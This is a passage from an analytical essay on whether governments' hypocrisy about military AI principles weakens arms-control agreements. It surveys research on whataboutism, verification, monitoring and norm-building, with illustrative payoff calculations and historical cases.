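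Their main example is hacking. American officials had been preparing a public campaign against Chinese hacking, which might have ended in criminal charges. Chinese officials knew that the United States was hacking them too, but did not criticise it publicly, to avoid damaging relations. After the leaks, China's defence ministry publicly accused Washington of hypocrisy, and Farrell and Finnemore wrote that Washington had been forced to abandon its campaign.

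That judgment was premature. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The American case had always rested on a distinction between stealing commercial secrets and spying on armed forces. Farrell and Finnemore expected this distinction to be ignored, but the 2015 agreement adopted it. Chinese hacking of American companies seems to have declined for a time, though by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the deal. Even such a prominent exposure of hypocrisy did not stop the two governments from agreeing on a limit two years later, though it may have delayed them.

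In a reply excerpted in Crooked Timber's *More on US hypocrisy*, Michael Cohen argued that the two scholars had also overstated the hypocrisy. He found that very few of the hundreds of thousands of diplomatic cables leaked in 2010 by Chelsea Manning, an American soldier, showed a wide gap between what American officials said and what they did. The cables revealed more hypocrisy among some allies. Saudi Arabia, for instance, had privately urged Washington to attack Iran while publicly opposing an attack.

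Farrell and Finnemore argued that a government whose hypocrisy is exposed can either start practising what it preaches or stop preaching. They preferred the first because they feared that other states would copy an openly selfish America and that cooperation would unravel. Their later essay *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs* defends some hypocrisy as a middle course between abandoning all ideals and refusing to deal with any unsavoury government. Another, *Trump's No Hypocrite*, argues that Donald Trump is inconsistent but not hypocritical, since a hypocrite has to understand the norms he is evading, and that this is bad for the international order. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, with its impatience towards safeguards, comes fairly close to the option they warned against, which is to stop preaching.

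If the United States harms agreements both by failing to live up to its stated principles and by stating none, almost any failed negotiation will seem to confirm the theory that hypocrisy weakens agreements. That makes the theory hard to refute. A narrower claim can be tested, namely that a *documented* gap between a government's words and actions makes other governments less willing to accept or enforce a limit.

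In military AI, few gaps between what governments say and do are documented well enough that other governments can't ignore them. The Israeli army disputes what the anonymous officers said about Lavender, so a government that would prefer to ignore their testimony still can. By Farrell and Finnemore's reasoning, an official log of how long officers spent on each target would do much more damage than the testimony did.

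### Hypocrisy costs

In *Weapons of Mass Migration*, Kelly Greenhill, a political scientist at Tufts University, studies how weak governments can use a strong government's principles against it. She examines rulers who create or threaten large movements of people to extract concessions. She attributes the European Union's decision in the mid-2000s to lift the rest of its arms embargo on Libya at least partly to this kind of pressure.

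The method works best against a government that has made moral promises. Suppose a ruler threatens to let a hundred thousand people cross into a neighbouring democracy that has promised to protect refugees. Some of its voters want the border closed and others want the promise kept. If the government turns people away, it suffers what Greenhill calls "hypocrisy costs", the political damage from visibly betraying a professed standard. Letting everyone in would also do damage, so meeting the ruler's demands may be the least harmful option. Liberal democracies are the most likely targets, but a reviewer on the Belfer Center's *Weapons of Mass Migration* page adds that authoritarian China is also vulnerable, as North Korea has shown.

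Greenhill's argument is about migration, but it also applies to weapons in two ways. First, an enemy can deliberately put a pledge to the test. By placing launchers among apartment blocks, it makes its opponent either hold fire or break a public pledge to spare civilians, and breaking a more solemn pledge does more political damage. Second, a prudent government may foresee this and promise less. If so, the fear of being accused of hypocrisy could weaken an agreement before anyone has broken it, because negotiators who fear being held to clear wording will ask for vague wording. This may partly explain American diplomats' attachment to the "flexible" phrase about human judgment, although they give other reasons.

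The same lapse will usually hurt a government with a free press, an opposition and courts more than one without them. Negotiators from democracies may therefore resist limits because they expect the limits to embarrass only them.

### Four ways an agreement could suffer

None of this work explains step by step how a broken ethics code would cause an arms agreement to fail. Busby and Greenhill (2015) write in *Ain't that a Shame* that even the much larger literature on "naming and shaming", or exposing governments that break their commitments, had not settled how the practice works or when it fails. The arguments do suggest four mechanisms, which can operate together, though a government could in principle be subject to only one.

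The simplest argument is that hypocrisy makes a government's promises less believable. A government that joins a ban gives something up and relies on others to do the same. It cannot see their intentions, so it looks at their conduct elsewhere, including whether they follow their own published rules.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how a single lapse can change a decision. Suppose a government gains 3 from joining a ban if the other side complies, loses 2 from joining if the other side cheats, and gets 0 from staying out. If *p* is the chance that the other side complies, joining is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2, which is positive when *p* exceeds 0.4. The government initially estimates *p* at 0.6, so joining is worth 1 and it intends to sign.

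Then the government sees the other side break its own ethics code for military AI. It believes that a sincere government, meaning one that would comply with the ban, has a 0.3 chance of such a lapse and an insincere one has a 0.9 chance. Of 100 governments like the other side, 60 are sincere, and 18 of those lapse. The other 40 are insincere, and 36 of those lapse. Only 18 of the 54 that lapse are sincere, so the government's estimate of the chance that the other side is sincere falls from 0.6 to one third. Joining is now worth about −0.33, so the government stays out, even though the lapse did it no direct harm and the terms of the ban have not changed.

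The result depends heavily on the government's starting estimate and on how much it learns from the lapse. If it thought that half of all sincere states lapse in this way, its estimate would fall only to about 0.45, and it would still sign. It would also sign if it had started with an estimate above two thirds. A cynic who expects sincere and insincere governments to break ethics codes equally often would learn nothing from a lapse. Hypocrisy therefore does the most damage to trust when observers had expected better and the broken standard was clear enough that a sincere government would have kept it. Most military AI principles are not that clear, so an alleged breach of them is weak evidence of bad faith.

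The example also assumes that a state which breaks an ethics code will break a treaty. This is doubtful because a code is a policy that a new minister can change, while a ratified treaty is law, and some governments that are careless about their codes still take treaties seriously. It also leaves out inspections, which would matter a great deal. The arithmetic would be the same if the report of the lapse were false but the government believed it.

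A sacrifice that looks unfair can also weaken an agreement. A government may be quite confident that others will comply but object to giving up more than its share. Its opposition and its generals object too, asking why they should give up a weapon at the urging of a state that excuses its own conduct or its friends'. Farrell and Finnemore mention the standard nuclear case, in which Washington pressed some states to abandon nuclear ambitions while tacitly accepting Israel's weapons and making a civilian nuclear deal with India.

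Using the same illustrative numbers, suppose that criticism at home lowers the government's payoff from signing by 1. Joining is now worth 2 if the other side complies and −3 if it cheats, so signing is worthwhile only if the chance of compliance exceeds 0.6. A government that puts the chance at exactly 0.6 no longer gains by joining, although it trusts the other side as much as before. More reassurance about compliance might persuade it to sign, but only fairer terms or better conduct by the sponsor would answer the critics' complaint. In military AI, such a complaint could easily come from a small state that relies on cheap autonomous drones to hold off a larger neighbour. It might see a ban on those drones as a poor bargain if the sponsors kept their large air forces and the targeting software that goes with them.

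Hypocrisy can also weaken existing agreements by undermining a leading state's standing to criticise violators. Most arms agreements have no enforcement body, so they depend on someone to accuse a violator and persuade others to join in sanctions or at least condemnation. When the violator replies that the accuser does the same, governments that want to avoid the cost of sanctions accept this as a reason not to join. The coalition stays small and the violator faces little punishment. Other states notice, which makes the next violation a little more likely.

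Logically the reply is weak, since poison gas is just as harmful whether or not the accuser once used it. *Waving the Banner of Democracy* (2024), an essay about sanctions against autocracies, uses the term "inaction puzzle" for the question of why a charge of hypocrisy should change anyone's judgment of an action, rather than of the character of the person who takes it. One sensible answer is that people use the accuser's character as evidence. If a state ignores the same offence when its friends commit it, its sudden concern probably has another motive, and a third country has reason to wonder whether the accusation is accurate and whether the punishment will be proportionate.

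The last mechanism works through states that never wanted the agreement. A government that refuses a popular limit on weapons loses some reputation, and a sponsor's hypocrisy gives it a more respectable reason to refuse. If the charge of hypocrisy were only a pretext, the government would refuse even without it. Under this mechanism, some governments would otherwise join. Suppose, again for illustration, that a reluctant government would lose 1 by joining and 1.5 in criticism by refusing without an excuse. It joins. If the sponsor's record gives it an excuse that halves the criticism, it loses only 0.75 by refusing and stays out. Its motive is insincere, but the sponsor's conduct still changes the result. A government that would lose 10 by joining would refuse with or without the excuse. So this mechanism matters only for governments that are nearly indifferent between joining and refusing,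 and nobody knows how many of those there are. Under the CCW's consensus rule, one could be enough to block an agreement.

Polansky objects in *Hypocrisy Is Not a Real Problem in World Politics* (2024) that people tend to assume without proof that hypocrisy harms a state's position. That is a fair criticism of the essays, which rely mostly on selected cases. Experiments can test parts of the argument more directly.

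### Experiments on whataboutism

In May 2021 Belarus forced a Ryanair airliner to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident who was on board. The United States and the European Union condemned it. In a typical piece of whataboutism, Russia's foreign ministry answered that both had reacted very differently in 2013, when a plane carrying Bolivia's president had to land in Vienna because of a false report that Edward Snowden was aboard.

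Chow and Levin (2024), political scientists at the University of Hong Kong, say in *6+1 Questions* that they began studying the tactic after it kept coming up in interviews about Russian interference in the 2016 US election. They wanted to know whether it changes Americans' views of US government policy. In August and September 2021 they surveyed 2,452 American adults online. Each participant read two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave 60 million dollars to an opposition candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, it held refugees in overcrowded centres with violent guards and planned to deport them, including unaccompanied children, to countries where some had already died. In both, the US government condemned the conduct and threatened punishment.

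The survey software then randomly varied the offending country and its government's response. The country was Russia, Turkey or Germany. An earlier survey had shown that Americans disliked Russia, liked Germany and were neutral toward Turkey. The government declined to comment, denied the charge, or accused the United States of a double standard. The accusation referred to a similar recent American misdeed, a similar one from decades ago, or an unrelated one, the torture of terrorism suspects at Guantanamo and elsewhere. Participants then said whether they approved of the US government's conduct and whether they would support economic sanctions.

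A reply that cited a recent and similar misdeed cut approval of the American position by 18 percentage points compared with no comment, and support for sanctions by 10 points. Citing older misdeeds cut them by 13 and 9 points. Citing an unrelated misdeed cut approval by 7 points and had no clear effect on support for sanctions. A reasonable person might respond in roughly this way, since an accuser who did the same thing last year looks worse than one who did it in the 1950s or did something else.

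The source of the reply made little difference. Approval fell by 21 points when the reply came from Russia and by 22 when it came from Germany. The effects for Turkey were smaller and less consistent, possibly because participants already knew about its part in the Syrian refugee crisis. Complaints from distrusted, hostile governments can do harm, contrary to a common assumption, because people do not need to trust the messenger if they can check the facts about their own country.

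In January 2022 the researchers repeated the experiment with 3,200 Americans and let the US government reply. An American spokesperson either dismissed the comparison as a distraction, admitted fault and pointed to reforms, or justified American conduct. To justify it, the spokesperson claimed that the US had defended democracy in the election story and cited the country's refugee aid in the refugee story. None of the replies repaired the damage in the election story. In the refugee story dismissal also failed, but citing refugee aid won back about 8 points of approval and admitting fault about 11. Admitting fault therefore seems to be the best available reply, though governments seldom choose it.

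To find out why approval fell, the researchers also measured whether participants thought that American criticism reflected a genuine commitment, whether the United States was the right country to police such conduct, and whether it was morally equivalent to the country it accused. Doubts about its sincerity accounted for nearly 32 per cent of the fall in approval, doubts about its right to police others for about 12 per cent, and moral equivalence for about 5 per cent. About half of the effect remains unexplained. These estimates are less secure than the headline results, because the researchers randomised the replies but not the doubts, and someone who already disapproves may report doubts as a justification. Still, the pattern agrees with Finnemore, since participants minded more that their country did not seem to mean what it said than that it was no better than others.

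These experiments support the claim about standing better than any of the others, but they are a fairly easy test of it. Chow and Levin's *Appendix of Diplomacy of Whataboutism and U.S. Foreign Policy Attitudes* shows that the survey text had independent fact-checkers confirm every foreign accusation. In a real dispute over military AI, the accused government would cite a classified system, and nobody could confirm much. The appendix also reports a pilot survey of 425 people with a somewhat different result. In the pilot, citing American misdeeds lowered belief in American moral superiority but did not change whether people thought American criticism was justified. The main surveys were much larger and better designed, so they deserve more weight, but the pilot suggests that the effect may depend on how researchers ask the question.

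Other limits of the study matter more for arms control. Every participant was American, and both stories concerned election interference or refugees, not weapons or a treaty. Participants judged whether to punish a foreign country, whereas governments negotiating in Geneva decide whether to accept limits on themselves. The participants were also members of the public, who have little influence on the wording of a protocol. Chow and Levin say they wanted to survey American political elites as well but lacked the money. They also leave open how whataboutism affects the publics of third countries that hear it. Those countries matter most for an arms agreement because they decide whether to sign it and whether to join sanctions.

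### Later experiments, including one on officials

Two later experiments fill part of the gap. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) asked about 2,800 Americans in September 2024 to imagine that an unnamed country had apparently invaded its neighbour or rounded up its political opponents. The accused government declined to comment, denied the facts, said the rule was obsolete, or accepted the rule but claimed special circumstances, such as the need to defend itself against terrorists. Some participants then read a rebuttal from a United Nations expert body.

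Pleading special circumstances worked best. It lowered people's willingness to punish the country by 0.28 on the researchers' combined scale, about 50 per cent more than the effect of the country's past record of obeying international law. Denial lowered it by 0.16, and attacking the rule had no statistically clear effect. The UN rebuttal cancelled the benefit of denial but only reduced that of pleading special circumstances.

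The researchers then showed the same stories to officials. They wrote to about 22,000 LinkedIn users who worked in the foreign and defence ministries of nine countries, and received 285 usable answers. The officials responded much as the American public had. This is some evidence that Chow and Levin's results would also hold for diplomats, but it is modest because only 2 per cent of the people contacted took part, and 56 per cent of those who answered were American.

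Morse and Pratt did not test whataboutism, and their results give mixed support to the view that hypocrisy weakens agreements. They confirm that an accused government can reduce its punishment with words alone, even among professionals. But the accused government in their study did this without mentioning anyone else's wrongdoing. A violator would still have good excuses against an accuser with a clean record, so the accuser's hypocrisy may add less to the violator's defence than the 18-point drop suggests. No experiment has yet directly compared whataboutism with other excuses.

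People were not persuaded by claims that a ban on aggression was out of date, so a violator does better to leave the ban alone and argue about the particular case or the accuser. Whataboutism does this, and it could weaken enforcement for years without anyone openly challenging the rule. However, both rules that Morse and Pratt studied are old and widely accepted. Rules on autonomous weapons are new and unsettled, so attacks on their validity might be much more persuasive.

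Other survey evidence suggests that Americans do not hold allies to a lower standard on human rights. In two surveys in 2022 and 2023, about 5,000 Americans considered whether to bomb a country that was about to build a nuclear weapon. In the larger survey, support was about 48 per cent if the country tortured or imprisoned people for their beliefs and 37 per cent if it did not. This gap was almost the same whether or not the country was an American ally. If that is right, a government that excuses allies is out of step with its own public, and a rival that exposes the double standard may find that public receptive. However, some earlier studies found that people go easier on strategic partners over sanctions or aid, so the question is not settled.

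Morse and Pratt also found hints that officials from different countries respond to different arguments. Appeals to special circumstances swayed officials from the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, but not those from India, Pakistan, South Africa, Nigeria and the Philippines. Denials swayed the second group but not the first. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the pattern may be due to chance. If the pattern is real, it matters for military AI because rich states tend to defend their systems by citing circumstances, such as the speed of modern war or the conduct of their enemies. Those arguments may persuade their allies but have little effect on the other states whose signatures an agreement would need.

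## The case that security interests decide

Experiments can show whether an excuse persuades people, but not why a government needed one. Many arms control specialists think that governments decide on security grounds, then look for public arguments, including complaints about hypocrisy, to justify the decision. On this view, a government accepts a limit when the weapon offers it little advantage, when it can check that its rivals are complying, and when it can respond if they cheat.

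Even governments that favour limits on military AI describe the problem in terms of security. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters in February 2026 that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries moved fast.

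Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes much further, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to upset it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, similarly doubts that hostile governments will limit weapons they consider critical. This is too strong, because American and Soviet aims were opposed for forty years, yet the two governments capped their long-range missiles in 1972 and agreed in 1987 to destroy their land-based intermediate-range ones. A useful theory has to explain why such rivals agree to limit some weapons and not others.

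### Which limits governments accept

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) study many past attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties, to explain why some succeed and others fail. Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09. He and Lamberth think success depends on whether states want a limit (desirability) and whether they can make it work (feasibility).

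Governments decide whether a limit on a weapon is desirable by weighing the weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and military value counts most. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than poison gas, but they give their owners an advantage that nothing else does. The nuclear powers have therefore kept them, while most states have given up gas.

For a limit to be feasible, the rule must be clear, armies must be able to obey it during a war, states must be able to see whether others are obeying it, and the number of states that have to agree should be small. The ban on blinding lasers has held partly because it is narrow. Soldiers may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, which serve much the same purpose. Early twentieth-century rules on submarines and bombers held up less well because they allowed the weapons and restricted only their use. In wartime, states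 went on to use the weapons against prohibited targets.

Scharre and Lamberth think that once a war has started, fear of retaliation restrains armies more than law or reputation does. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate with gas.

Hypocrisy is not among their factors, but they did not set out to test it, and it can affect one of the factors they do list, how horrible a weapon seems. That is partly a moral judgment, and a sponsor that condemns a weapon while using it freely gives others a reason to think the weapon can't be so bad.

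### Why governments refuse inspections

An arms race makes both sides poorer, yet rivals rarely agree to stop. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this explanation incomplete, because a government can prove that it is not arming by letting the other side monitor it. With enough monitoring, they write, "there is no need for trust".

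Their model has one government that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the watched government keeps its side of a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which the watcher can use to reward compliance. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better monitoring raises τ and makes cheating less attractive. The formula has no term for honesty, so even a notorious hypocrite will keep the deal if the watcher is likely enough to catch it cheating.

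Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. Monitoring therefore has to be good enough to catch cheating without giving the monitoring side a decisive military advantage. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, even sincere governments will not reach a deal.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could hardly miss a battleship that took years to build. But a factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so limits on aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain refused. Its internal papers show that the Admiralty feared inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard".

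A government that refuses limits for a secret security reason can't state that reason publicly. It needs a different one, and a complaint about the sponsor's record is convenient because it reveals nothing secret. Many pretexts may arise this way. If so, anyone who studies only public statements will overestimate the role of hypocrisy and underestimate that of security. Internal government papers on military AI, which could help correct this error, will probably stay closed for decades.

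The Cold War also supports this case. Washington and Moscow accused each other of hypocrisy almost continuously, so the accusations cannot easily explain why they agreed at some times and not at others. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to monitoring. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the 1972 limits succeeded after satellites let each side check the other. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then concluded it could not accept them on its own soil. Negotiators later devised a narrower scheme, using a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of others, and the two sides signed a treaty in 1987. Trust may also have helped, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power by then.

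Their account of Iraq fits the theory less neatly than they suggest. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. They explain that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspections to overthrow him. He had good reason to, as the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Saddam faced a security problem, but it began with Washington's bad faith in using disarmament inspections against his regime. That bad faith helped to wreck the monitoring, which was supposed to make it unnecessary to rely on sincerity.

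### Checking software

Nearly all of Scharre and Lamberth's factors weigh against limits on military AI. The technology is valuable, as the much higher hit rates of Ukraine's self-guiding drones suggest. Many states and companies can build it, and a rule of "no AI" would be less clear than "no gas". Verifying compliance may be the hardest part.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurement. By their account, the banned Soviet SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors have no equivalent measurement for AI, because the software setting that makes a drone wait for approval gives off nothing they could detect.

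Inspectors would have to examine the software. Scharre and Lamberth note that even if a government allowed this, it could install a different version after the inspectors left, far faster than anyone can build a missile. The CCW draft that Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt in September 2026 listed several elements of human control, including limits on the time, area and number of attacks, a guarantee that only a person can change the system's targets, and a way to switch it off. An army could quickly demonstrate an off switch to inspectors, but that would not show whether the thousands of drones still in storage had one.

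Limits on decision-support systems are even harder to verify, because a log detailed enough to show inspectors that officers were using real judgment would also reveal how the army finds its targets.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, show that other military technologies share this problem. They classified 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Widely used technologies whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart fall into what they call a "dead zone". Inspections of these would have to be intrusive and would reveal a great deal else. In the late 1970s, for example, American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one.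 The Americans denied that the Shuttle was meant for this but struggled to find a way to prove it. Vaynman and Volpe put modern drones in the dead zone and expect AI to join them. The only agreement they found covering a technology in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

Partial solutions exist, but each has a serious drawback. States could base limits on visible features, for instance by banning all small armed drones, whether autonomous or not. That would be easier to check, but Ukraine would have to give up the piloted drones it depends on. Engineers might also build checks into the weapons' chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers this, calls the idea "still quite speculative", and warns that a state could stop the verification at any moment. Much other research, such as *Verifying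 International Agreements on AI* (2025), concerns large-scale AI, whereas a drone's guidance software can run on a small onboard computer.

### The example with verification

In the earlier example, a government gained 3 from joining a ban if the other side complied and lost 2 if the other side cheated. Verification reduces that loss, because a government that detects cheating early can respond before it suffers much harm. Suppose the loss falls to 0.5. If *p* is again the chance that the other side complies, joining is worth 3*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = 3.5*p* − 0.5, which is positive when *p* exceeds about 0.14. The other side's breach of its own ethics code had lowered the government's estimate of *p* from 0.6 to one third, which was enough to keep it out of the ban, but with verification it still joins.

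| Loss if the other side cheats | Chance of compliance needed to join | Value of joining at 0.6 | Value of joining at one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no verification) | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 1.5 (weak verification) | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 (good verification) | 0.14 | 1.60 | 0.67 |

Inspections do not have to be very good to make a difference. In this example, the government joins if they cut the loss below 1.5. But inspectors may also learn secrets. If those secrets are worth 1 to the government, the value of joining falls to 3.5*p* − 1.5, and the government needs a chance of compliance above 0.43, slightly more than it needed without inspections. Criticism at home over unfair terms has the same effect if it also lowers the value of joining by 1.

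A strong reply from those who think hypocrisy matters is that trust matters most where inspections do not work, which seems to be the case for AI. If the loss from betrayal stays close to 2, a broken ethics code can still decide the matter.

Vaynman and Volpe's evidence suggests that governments refuse limits on weapons they cannot inspect, rather than relying on trust. That is often true, but governments do sometimes accept limits without formal checks. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Some of these treaties probably cover weapons that few states wanted, or whose use would be obvious. Wan and colleagues also conclude that rivals needed mutual trust before they would accept inspections, whereas Coe and Vaynman treat monitoring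 as a substitute for trust. The Iraqi case gives some support to Wan and colleagues, because a government will not admit inspectors it takes for spies.

Even without inspectors, retaliation might reduce what an army loses if its enemy breaks an agreement. An army whose drones already have an autonomous mode could switch it on soon after discovering that its enemy had done so, which would leave the enemy with only a brief advantage. But the army would have to notice the violation, and it may struggle to tell an autonomous attack from one that a pilot began. Both sides would also have to keep the weapon ready, so the agreement could limit its use but not its possession.

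### Two tests

Both views predict plenty of complaints about hypocrisy, so the complaints don't show which view is right. A better test is how accusers respond when the accused government reforms. If hypocrisy was keeping them out of an agreement, some should join or start helping with enforcement, but if it was a pretext, they will find another complaint.

Nuclear diplomacy offers a rough test of whether reducing perceived hypocrisy wins cooperation. In 2009 President Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, and in 2010 his government reduced their role in its strategy. Ford (2010), a former American nonproliferation official, argued in *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* that the promised cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons had not followed. Sagan (2011), in *After the Nuclear Posture Review*, saw positive effects on other governments.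 *Lessons Learned from the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review*, a review of case studies, credits the change with helping that year's conference of Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty members to succeed. But governments give up little by being cooperative at a conference. Accepting tougher inspections or joining sanctions would be better evidence. Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, calls the evidence linking disarmament steps to specific results thin. Statistical work on nuclear arsenals has looked for the same link over a longer period.

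The nuclear trial also has a design flaw. A nuclear power that disarms becomes less hypocritical and less dangerous at the same time, so if its accusers then relax, the result fits both views. A better test would be a reform that changes a government's conduct but not its strength. For example, an army that began to publish how often its officers reject the targets its software proposes would be just as powerful as before. If governments that had cited its targeting record then softened their position on a treaty, that would be strong evidence against the security view.

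The other test compares governments that share a grievance but face different threats. They should act alike if the grievance drives their policy, but if security does, those with a dangerous neighbour should refuse limits that the others accept. The recent European withdrawals from the landmine treaty, which Al-Monitor (2026) attributes to Russian threats, fit the security view, though no country left mainly because of a sponsor's hypocrisy.

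Analysts who already know how a government voted can nearly always find a threat to explain it, so they should rate each government's threats and grievances before looking at its vote. For military AI, a fair test would compare states that rely on cheap drones to hold off a larger neighbour with states that make the same complaints about the great powers but have no such neighbour.

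## The case that imperfectly kept promises can still build norms

When a government breaks a promise and then makes excuses, it concedes that the promise applied to it. Critics can use that concession against it and its successors for years. Some scholars and commentators therefore think a rule that governments profess and often break is still worth having, and that more harm comes when they stop professing it. The idea goes back at least to the seventeenth-century French moralist La Rochefoucauld, who called hypocrisy the tribute that vice pays to virtue.

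### Rules that outlast their breaches

The longest-running example is the rule that states should stay out of each other's internal affairs. Krasner (2001) recounts in *Rethinking the sovereign state model* that the jurists Christian Wolff and Emmerich de Vattel made it an explicit principle in the later eighteenth century. Latin American governments, which were weak and had reason to fear intervention, championed it in the nineteenth century. The United States formally accepted it only in the 1930s. Stronger states broke it throughout. For example, foreign bondholders' committees regulated finances in some Balkan states, and after 1945 the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on its satellites.

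Krasner, a political scientist, calls this pattern "organized hypocrisy". Leaders endorse norms that conflict, such as non-intervention and universal human rights, so honouring one can mean breaking the other. They also answer to several audiences who want to hear different things. And since no authority above states can stop them, leaders usually put interests ahead of principles when the two conflict.

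Krasner's history gives this view only partial support. It shows that a rule can survive even when states constantly break it, but Krasner does not think such rules restrain strong states very much. Sovereignty is also an easy case, because every government wants it for itself and has a reason to keep repeating the rule, while a ban on a useful weapon has no such built-in support.

Judges have gone further than Krasner. In 1984 Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for arming rebels and mining its harbours. The ICJ (1986) held that a rule can be law without perfect compliance, as long as states generally follow it and others treat departures as breaches. A violator that defends itself by appealing to an exception within the rule confirms the rule, even if the excuse is bad. The law might change if a violator claimed a new right and other states accepted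 the claim. American officials had given political reasons for intervening in other countries, such as those countries' ideology or level of armaments, but their legal defence was collective self-defence, a recognised exception. The court concluded that the rule against intervention stood and that the United States had broken it.

The judges also used American pledges as evidence. In 1965 the United States voted for a General Assembly declaration against intervention but said it was "only a statement of political intention". When the Assembly repeated the substance in 1970, American diplomats added no such caveat, and the judges counted this against the United States.

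The judgment did little for Nicaraguans. The United States had withdrawn from the case, it never paid the compensation the court said it owed, and Congress approved another $100 million for the rebels that year.

### Why speakers end up partly bound

The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster has tried to explain how insincere words could affect conduct. He writes of "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", a phrase that Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* applies to the drafting of Italy's constitution after the Second World War. People arguing in public can seldom say "do this because it suits me", so even selfish speakers have to offer reasons that would apply to everyone.

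Justifying a position by appeal to a principle limits a speaker in two ways, which Elster (1997), in *Alchemies of the Mind*, calls the consistency constraint and the imperfection constraint. Speakers are penalized for inconsistent justifications, so they cannot easily drop a principle when it becomes awkward. They are also penalized for justifications that are too blatantly self-serving, so they do better to choose a principle that fits their interests imperfectly, which means giving something up.

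Suppose a country makes expensive long-range drones and its rival makes cheap short-range ones. The country would like to ban the cheap kind, but if it proposes a ban on armed drones costing less than 20,000 dollars, everyone will see why. So its diplomats propose a ban on drones that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, which would cover most of the rival's drones and one or two of its own. Some years later, somebody shows that the first country's newest model fails this test. Its government can withdraw the model, explain why the test does not apply, or drop a principle it has defended in public for years. Each option has a downside, though explaining is usually the least damaging.

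Elster does not claim that these constraints are tight. He has written that the plausible-sounding norms in wage bargaining number "well into three figures", and that only an inept group would fail to find one that justified its claim. In a 1995 article on constitution-making, he describes how the small American states in 1787 demanded equal influence for states while the large ones demanded equal influence for voters, so both could appeal to equality. He also argues that people can gain by pretending to care about the public interest only if some people really do care about it. This condition probably holds in the autonomous weapons talks, since many smaller states seem to want a treaty for its own sake.

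Publicity strengthens the constraints but makes compromise harder. The Americans who wrote their constitution in 1787 met in secret, which let them change their minds and strike hard bargains. The French assembly of 1789 met in public. Its members always argued in terms of the public interest, but they also grandstanded, and some voted against their convictions out of fear. Elster recommends combining closed committees with open plenaries. In an Italian example from Damele, the Christian Democrat Amintore Fanfani partly abandoned a motion he had sponsored while in a closed commission, which opened the way to an ambiguous compromise. Damele thinks he would have found this very difficult in public. Diplomats in Geneva face the same trade-off, because open sessions hold them to their principles but also make concessions embarrassing.

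### From pledge to restraint

On this view, a broken promise can still lead to restraint. When a government makes a public pledge and somebody documents a breach, critics can use the government's own words against it. The government must then justify its conduct, correct it, or openly repudiate the standard.

American treatment of prisoners after 2001 largely followed this pattern. The United States had ratified the convention against torture in 1994, and in June 2003 President George W. Bush said of the effort to eliminate torture that "we are leading this fight by example". In April 2004 CBS broadcast photographs of guards abusing prisoners at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison, and critics quoted the treaty and the president. Government lawyers had already written a justification in a secret 2002 memo, which counted physical pain as torture only if it was comparable to the pain of organ failure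 or death. They also argued that the law against torture could not constitutionally limit how the president ran a war, which came close to repudiating the standard in secret. The Justice Department withdrew the memo after it leaked in 2004.

The United States corrected its conduct in stages. Congress banned cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment of prisoners in 2005. In 2009 President Obama limited all interrogators to the methods in the army's manual, and Congress made that limit law in 2015. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on bringing back waterboarding and worse, but he did not do so in his first term.

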